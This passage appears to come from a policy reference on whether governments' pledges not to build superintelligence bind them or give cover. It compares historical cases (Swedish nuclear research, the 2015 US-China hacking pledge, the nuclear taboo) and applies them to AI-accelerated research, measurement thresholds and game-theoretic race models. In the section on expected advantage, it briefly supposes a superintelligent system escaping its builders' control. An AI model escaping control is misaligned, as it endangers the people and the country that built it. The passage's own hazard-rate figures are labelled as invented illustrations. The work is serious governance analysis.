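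Sweden became a leading advocate of disarmament during the same years. In 1961 Undén proposed at the United Nations that countries without nuclear weapons form a club and promise not to acquire them. From 1962 Alva Myrdal led the Swedish delegation to the disarmament talks in Geneva, and she later shared a Nobel Peace Prize for her work. In 1968 Sweden decided against a bomb and signed the NPT, and it closed the remaining research over the next few years.

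Sweden's parliament and newspapers had debated a possible bomb at length since the 1950s, but they knew much less about the details of the research. In 1985 the magazine *Ny Teknik* caused a scandal by reporting that work relevant to weapons had continued until 1972. A government inquiry concluded two years later that the researchers had kept to their instructions, though those instructions were broad.

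Sweden's nuclear policy probably wasn't organized hypocrisy, at least before 1968. Sweden was asking other countries for a commitment it had not yet made, and it said openly that it had not yet decided. After 1968, the remaining research looks more like a slow shutdown than an attempt to save the program.

The Swedish case offers some of the best support for the binding hypothesis, because Sweden gave up a bomb that it was able to build and its officers wanted. The longer Sweden campaigned abroad for disarmament, the stranger a Swedish bomb would have looked, and public opinion moved from fairly evenly split in 1957 to heavily opposed by the late 1960s. But the bomb was also becoming less attractive for other reasons. The air force wanted the money for aircraft, and many officers came to believe that the United States would help Sweden in a war anyway. American suppliers of nuclear fuel and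 technology required Sweden to use them only for peaceful purposes. Undén and his allies had opposed the bomb before they campaigned abroad, so the campaign may have resulted from their opposition rather than caused it.

Postponing the decision may have mattered more than any speech. Erlander used protection research to avoid choosing, which kept both sides in the party. In 1958 the research was a cover for the weapons program, but ten years later the delay had given opponents time to win. This fits Brunsson's account of organized hypocrisy, although the Swedish government's talk and actions eventually matched.

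### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced that neither country would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. The United States had long distinguished such theft from spying for national security, which it considered acceptable. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, notes that no Chinese leader had accepted the distinction before. Two months later, the G20 adopted almost the same wording.

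Of the five cases, only this one has anything like a monthly count of violations. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American cybersecurity company FireEye, tracked 72 groups that probably worked from China or for Chinese interests. These groups broke into 262 networks from early 2013 to mid-2016, including 182 that belonged to American organizations. FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters reported that China appeared to be keeping its pledge, in an article that Fortune ran as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

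FireEye itself was more cautious, because the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. According to more detailed figures from the same investigation, published by The Cipher Brief, operations fell from more than 60 in 2013 to just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the agreement, and then a handful. More than half of that decline came before the two presidents made the pledge. A further drop came in the summer of 2015, and FireEye suspected that China may have arranged it to avoid embarrassment during Xi's visit.

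The decline has several rival explanations. Xi was reorganizing the army and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private business, which would have included hacking on the side. In 2013, FireEye's Mandiant unit publicly traced years of corporate theft to one army unit. The US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, around when the decline began. In August 2015 the American press reported that Obama was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, and a week before Xi arrived Obama said publicly that measures were coming if the problem continued. FireEye attributed the decline to these factors combined and treated the agreement as part of a longer change.

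The figures might also exaggerate the fall. FireEye could see intrusions only where it had customers or sensors, and better hackers are harder to notice. In November 2015 the American counterintelligence chief said companies had given "no indication" of any change, according to the Observer Research Foundation. Some hackers may have moved to other targets, since the security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defense, nuclear and aviation industries had nearly tripled in early 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But American intelligence officials, who had sources FireEye lacked, quietly agreed that there had been a decline, MIT Technology Review reported.

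Thirteen of the groups kept hacking between September 2015 and June 2016, breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, including semiconductor makers and an aerospace firm. It is hard to say whether these intrusions broke the commitment. One group collected files on navigation software, which would be useful for both airliners and missiles. FireEye conceded that it often couldn't tell economic from military spying without knowing how the data was later used.

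By 2018 experts disagreed about whether the pledge still held. Mitchell (2018), in *CSIS' Lewis*, reported that James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, said in July that most people thought it did. In September, an Australian research institute examined China's pledge to the United States and similar ones to Australia and Germany, and judged that China was clearly or probably breaking all three. According to Segal, in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, much of the hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilled and chose their targets more carefully. He warned that without strong pushback, China would carry out fewer but more damaging operations.

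The two verdicts are compatible if China kept to the letter of the agreement. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* found fairly little evidence of blatant breaches, and suggested that the word "knowingly" had encouraged the government to use hackers whose work it could deny. Burke adds that the Trump administration began to treat economic security as part of national security, which gave China another justification. He also suggests that Xi may have seen the pledge as a personal promise to Obama that expired when Obama left office.

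In 2026 the United States and China again accused each other of spying. In June, witnesses told a US House committee that Chinese economic espionage now targets AI (Magnier, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, 2026). In September, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets for American spies. China's commerce ministry called this banditry and accused the United States of double standards (Xinhua, *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises*, 2026). Ellis's remarks don't by themselves show a breach, because the pledge allows spying on a company if the aim isn't to help a competitor, though few people in Beijing are likely to find that distinction convincing.

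The pledge seems to have had some effect for two or three years, because Obama was ready to impose sanctions. This modestly supports the binding hypothesis and matches the finding in the treaty statistics that enforcement matters. Later the pledge came closer to giving cover, since China could point to fewer attacks while the remaining ones did more harm.

### American officials and the nuclear taboo

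No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation explains only part of this, because the United States also held back in Korea and Vietnam, when its opponents had no nuclear weapons. In her account, people around the world had come to see nuclear weapons as different in kind from other weapons, and American leaders had to take that view into account whether or not they shared it.

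John Foster Dulles, who became US secretary of state in 1953, complained of a "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional weapons. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting that March, he and President Dwight Eisenhower agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". That October, the council adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". In 1955, Eisenhower told reporters he saw no reason not to use them against military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

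Tannenwald finds that in the early 1950s, U.S. officials mostly treated the taboo against using nuclear weapons as a nuisance. They worried about losing allies, especially the British, and about how Asians would react if the United States again used the bomb on an Asian country. They tried to get around the taboo by building smaller nuclear weapons, deploying them with troops and describing them as ordinary artillery, but the weapons never became ordinary. By the Vietnam War, she argues, several senior officials had accepted the taboo themselves and gave little serious thought to breaking it.

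Robert McNamara, the defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, revealed in 1983 that he had privately advised both never to use nuclear weapons first, and thought they had agreed. Official policy at the time allowed the United States to use them first if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked for a study of nuclear options against Iraqi troops. General Colin Powell, the senior American officer, wrote in his memoirs that the results were so discouraging that he had the study destroyed.

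American governments never endorsed the norm, so this isn't organized hypocrisy. They voted against a 1961 United Nations resolution condemning the use of nuclear weapons, and have always refused to promise not to use them first. McNamara did almost the reverse of organized hypocrisy, professing a readiness to use the weapons while privately advising against it. This partly supports the binding hypothesis, since a norm can evidently constrain leaders who dislike it and never signed it. But it also raises a problem for the hypothesis, because signing can't be what constrained them. Tannenwald gives most of the credit to protest movements, foreign governments and decades in which nobody used the bomb.

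There are good objections to her account. Powell's study found that nuclear weapons would have been of little military use, so they would have gone unused in the war even without a taboo. The political scientist T. V. Paul instead describes a tradition of non-use, which leaders keep up partly to avoid setting a precedent that others might follow. Surveys also cast doubt on how strong the taboo is among the public. In a 2017 article, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported that a majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. If most voters would accept this, the taboo must depend heavily on officials, and their successors might not share it.

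The taboo on using nuclear weapons also never applied to building them. The United States had a little over 1,000 warheads in 1953, when Dulles was complaining about the taboo, and more than 31,000 in 1967, by which time Tannenwald thinks his successors had accepted it.

### Comparing the cases

Testing deserves a separate row in the comparison, because the nuclear powers treated it so differently from the rest of their disarmament promises.

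| Case | How definite the norm was | Who could check | Domestic opposition to the program | Value of the weapon to the government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | High | Nobody | None that could organize | High | Grew for over a decade, then shrank as the state collapsed |
| Article VI disarmament | Low | US and Russia checked each other until New START expired; little elsewhere | Large in the West in the 1980s, weaker since | Very high | Large cuts after the Cold War, then modernization |
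| Nuclear test ban | High | Worldwide network of sensors | Moderate | Falling by the 1990s | No open tests by the five since 1996 |
| Swedish bomb | Low until 1968 | Parliament and American suppliers, in part | Strong, inside the ruling party | Disputed and falling | Abandoned |
| Commercial hacking | Medium | Security companies and spy agencies, in part | None visible in China | High, but other methods were available | Fewer attacks, then more selective ones |
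| Use of nuclear weapons | High | Everybody | Strong in the US and allied countries | Low in most wars | No use since 1945 |

Clear rules were not enough to restrain governments. The Biological Weapons Convention is worded more clearly than almost any declaration on AI, yet the Soviet Union violated it on a far larger scale than the violations in any other case. In three of the cases, vague wording let governments continue their programs without admitting a breach. They offered talks that led nowhere, described weapons research as protective, or stole designs that both an airline and an air force could use.

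Ease of monitoring better distinguishes the norms that governments kept from those they broke. Governments have most consistently kept the norms against using nuclear weapons in war and testing large ones, both of which are almost impossible to hide. The norm that a government broke most thoroughly was the ban on biological weapons, which can be made in a plant that looks like a vaccine factory. Hacking falls between these cases, both in how easily it can be detected and in how well governments have kept the norms against it. But monitoring without consequences did little to advance disarmament under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though warhead counts are published every year.

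Domestic opposition was decisive only in Sweden, where the opponents sat in the cabinet. Soviet citizens couldn't oppose a program they didn't know about. China's government had its own reasons to discipline the army, which helped the hacking pledge more than domestic campaigners could have. American protesters probably strengthened the taboo against using nuclear weapons, but they didn't stop the government from building them.

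The value of the weapon is the factor that most weakens the case that pledges bind, because governments gave up what they had come to need less. The test ban came when the most advanced nuclear powers had data from hundreds of explosions and were learning to simulate further tests on computers. Sweden gave up pursuing a bomb that its air force no longer wanted to pay for. Where the weapon still seemed essential, governments kept it and changed what they said, what they kept secret or how they interpreted the promise.

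But a weapon's value depends partly on the norm. A Swedish bomb became less useful partly because of how other countries would have reacted to it, and a nuclear strike in Korea looked less attractive because the United States would have lost its allies. With six cases and four factors that tend to occur together, nobody can work out how much each factor contributed. Sweden, for instance, had both strong domestic opponents and a bomb of falling value, and no case combines strong domestic opponents with a weapon that the government was sure it needed and could hide.

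The cases also differ in timing. A measurable change followed the hacking pledge within months but was wearing off after about three years. Sweden decided against a bomb ten years after its first protection research. Yeltsin admitted the Soviet breach of the convention seventeen years after the Soviet Union became a party to it, when the Soviet Union had already dissolved.

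## How far this evidence carries over to superintelligence

Governments ran the Soviet germ laboratories and the Swedish bomb research, and critics had years or decades to hold them to their promises. A company would probably build superintelligence, perhaps within a few years, and experts might disagree about whether it had been built. Most of these differences make a pledge less likely to work than the earlier evidence suggests, but a few make it more likely to work.

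### Companies build the systems

A government can endorse restraint and leave companies to build advanced AI. The White House accord of September comes close to this. Six companies signed it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under such an arrangement, a government has no program of its own to hide and can blame the company if something goes wrong.

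It also has a financial reason to look away. Biopreparat cost the Soviet state money, whereas AI companies support the American economy. Their capital spending may reach 2.5 percent of US output next year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, and AI stocks fell in September after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown.

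Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the line between companies and the state matters less than it seems. Governments buy AI from companies and may draw closer to them, and rivals will suspect a connection anyway. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. Other countries would probably blame the United States for a superintelligence even if it had only permitted a company to build it.

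Companies are also worse at keeping secrets than Biopreparat was. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly warned about the race toward self-improving AI. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI (reported in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Soviet laboratories had no shareholders to inform. But a taboo that banned only private development could push the work into classified projects, where it would be easier to hide.

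### The threshold is hard to define and to observe

No instrument can detect superintelligence the way sensors can detect a nuclear test from another continent. A treaty could set a numerical threshold instead, but people could still disagree about whether a system had reached it.

Anthropic's threshold, for example, is met when its AI is improving, or the company expects it to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. The company told investors it might soon meet this threshold, but Cotra concluded from published evidence that it already had.

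That evidence came from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. If a treaty had been set to take effect at 2.0, the two sides could reasonably have disagreed about whether that threshold had been reached.

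Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic had let METR in and was cooperating with it, so a foreign government's inspectors could expect to see less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

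A ban could avoid some of this by forbidding the steps toward superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, which satellites can see, and would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

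The second half of their argument is weaker now than when they made it. The companies whose models speed up AI research also sell models to ordinary customers, so an inspector who found a large data center would still have to determine what was running there.

### The expected advantage is large

Governments have mostly given up weapons they had come to need less, and few expect superintelligence to be one of those. The usual case for racing is that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that racing defeats its own purpose:

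- Rivals who believed it would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished.
- A system that could defeat the strongest armies would also endanger the country that built it if it escaped control, and a race would leave less time to prevent that.
- Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government.

Katzke and Futerman therefore think states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it believed the other would too. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

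Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, a state needs very little confidence in its rival, which is why Katzke and Futerman believe imperfect inspections could be enough.

But the result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were above 10, the state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A president who trusts the engineers to control the system will assign a high value to racing alone.

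Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this could happen. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise. A government that cared only about its own survival would build it, despite the danger to everyone else.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the companies seem to treat their own rivalry as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

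The argument against racing to build a system is persuasive when nobody expects to control it, but weaker when a government believes it can. A government in a race has a strong incentive to believe this.

Even in a trust dilemma, endorsing a taboo reveals little about a state's plans. A state that means to race gets a payoff of 2 if its rival holds back and only 1 if the rival races too, so it has a reason to endorse the taboo to encourage the rival to hold back. Katzke and Futerman call a public pledge a relatively weak commitment, and doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

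### One breach may be irreversible

Most norms survive being broken, as sovereignty did in Greece. After a breach, other states can complain, punish the offender and restate the rule.

Other states may be unable to punish a government effectively for building superintelligence. If the system escaped control, punishing the government that built it would not restore control. If its owner kept control, other states might be too weak to punish anyone. Patell and Guest call a version of this the power shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger.

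High average compliance would therefore be less reassuring than usual. Suppose ten developers could build superintelligence and each had a 5 percent chance of breaking the ban over a decade. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one broke it would be about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Irreversibility might also make leaders more careful, as Katzke and Futerman hope. And the first breach of a well-designed ban might be an undeclared data center or a forbidden experiment, discovered while other countries could still cut off the offender's chips. If a ban covered only finished superintelligence, its first breach would come when punishment might no longer work. This is a strong reason to ban earlier steps as well, even though doing so forbids more harmless work.

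### Time may be short

Sweden's decision against nuclear weapons and Russia's admission about its biological weapons each took ten years or more. States may not have that long with AI, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If they could do so without people, that would be full recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In one recurring test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. It made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI.

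Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra also calls this kind of extrapolation naive and says it implies superintelligence within a year. Neither treats it as a settled forecast.

The trend could stall, though Anthropic considers this unlikely. It suggests that more computing power and data might not produce good judgment about which problems to work on, or that chips and electricity might run short. Its evidence on judgment is mixed. It asked models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. The best model beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This is clear progress, but the test included only moments selected because the researcher had chosen poorly.

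A pledge could still help by causing delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Any government could use the same reason to justify continuing its own development.

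### How a state could make restraint credible

Patell and Guest, of the research organizations GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, studied how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it had the means. This is a different promise from the taboo, but much of their analysis also applies to a promise not to build.

In their model of public pledges, a state that wants to exploit its lead will keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. If the penalty is smaller, the state will usually still sign as readily as one that intends to keep the promise, because refusing might provoke an attack. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, which fits the survey experiments. The next president may also have different aims.

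A promise not to build superintelligence has one advantage, which is that states are tempted to break it while the project is unfinished, when allies, suppliers and rivals can still penalize them severely.

They think spending money to look sincere doesn't help much, because an aggressive state would gladly pay to keep its rivals calm. They see more promise in deposits that a state forfeits if it breaks its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. If the United States broke a ban on building, it would then lose both valuable property and some of the means to continue. But the host would need to know what the chips were computing, or the United States could train the forbidden system on them.

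Patell and Guest also suggest automatic punishment. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar rule could spare governments a long argument over whether to respond, though a false alarm would be damaging. Patell and Guest admit that their stronger mechanisms are speculative and far outside normal national security policy. They are more optimistic about combining several weaker measures when rivals are merely unsure of American intentions.

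Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, assumes that trust will not develop. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone or an unusual jump in computing power. When the signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before anyone reached the dangerous ability. Inspections would only need to be good enough that cheating was not worth the risk.

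Someone would have to check those signs inside the laboratories. The independent evaluators Amodei proposes, who would have employee-like access, could do some of this checking, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But Wagman points out that evaluators inside an American company can't tell Washington what is happening in China. The bargain also has to appeal to the side that is behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal that makes it permanently second, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one.

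These proposals would do more to support a taboo than another declaration of principle would. Wagman's is the most practical because it doesn't require anyone to define superintelligence, but the METR assessment suggests that the two countries would also argue about the warning signs.

### How long a pledge would need to work

Cover and binding could both happen, one after the other. The following illustration is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented.

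Suppose that without an endorsement, a superintelligence program faces a yearly stopping rate of 0.04, or roughly a 4 percent chance of being stopped each year. After an endorsement, critics relax and the rate falls to 0.02 for five years. Then officials and campaigners begin to use the pledge, and the rate rises to 0.12. The chance that the program has been stopped within *T* years is

1 − exp(−*sum of the yearly rates*).

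| Years available | Chance of stopping with endorsement | Chance of stopping without |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 11% |
| 5 | 10% | 18% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 15 | 73% | 45% |

The same pledge nearly halves the chance of stopping a program that needs three years to finish, and greatly improves the chance of stopping one that needs fifteen. The two lines cross at 6.25 years. In general, they cross at

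*L* × (*b* − *c*) / (*b* − *n*),

where *L* is the length of the cover period, *c* is the rate during it, *b* is the later binding rate and *n* is the rate without an endorsement.

| Change to the example | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25 years |
| Cover lasts 2 years | 2.5 years |
| Cover lasts 10 years | 12.5 years |
| No chance of stopping during the cover period | 7.5 years |
| Binding rate is 0.06 | 10 years |
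| Binding rate is 0.04 or lower | Never |
| Rate without endorsement is 0.08 | 12.5 years |

Nobody has measured these rates for AI, so the figure of 6.25 years is only illustrative. The calculation still shows why two people who agree about how pledges work could disagree about whether to want one, because they expect superintelligence at different times. It also shows the value of shortening the cover period, perhaps through inspections or agreed warning signs.

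The order could also be reversed. The Chinese-American pledge on hacking seems to have worked best at first and then worn off. If an AI pledge raised the stopping rate to 0.12 for three years and the rate then fell to 0.02, the chance of stopping a three-year program would be 30 percent, compared with 11 percent without the pledge. The pledge would still make stopping more likely for any program that took less than 15 years.

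Someone who expects endorsement to provide cover first but doesn't know how much time is left can weigh each possibility by how likely it is. With the original rates, endorsement lowers the chance of stopping the program by about 5 percentage points if there are 3 years left and raises it by about 28 points if there are 15. If those were the only two possibilities, endorsement would be the better choice unless the chance of having only 3 years was above about 83 percent.
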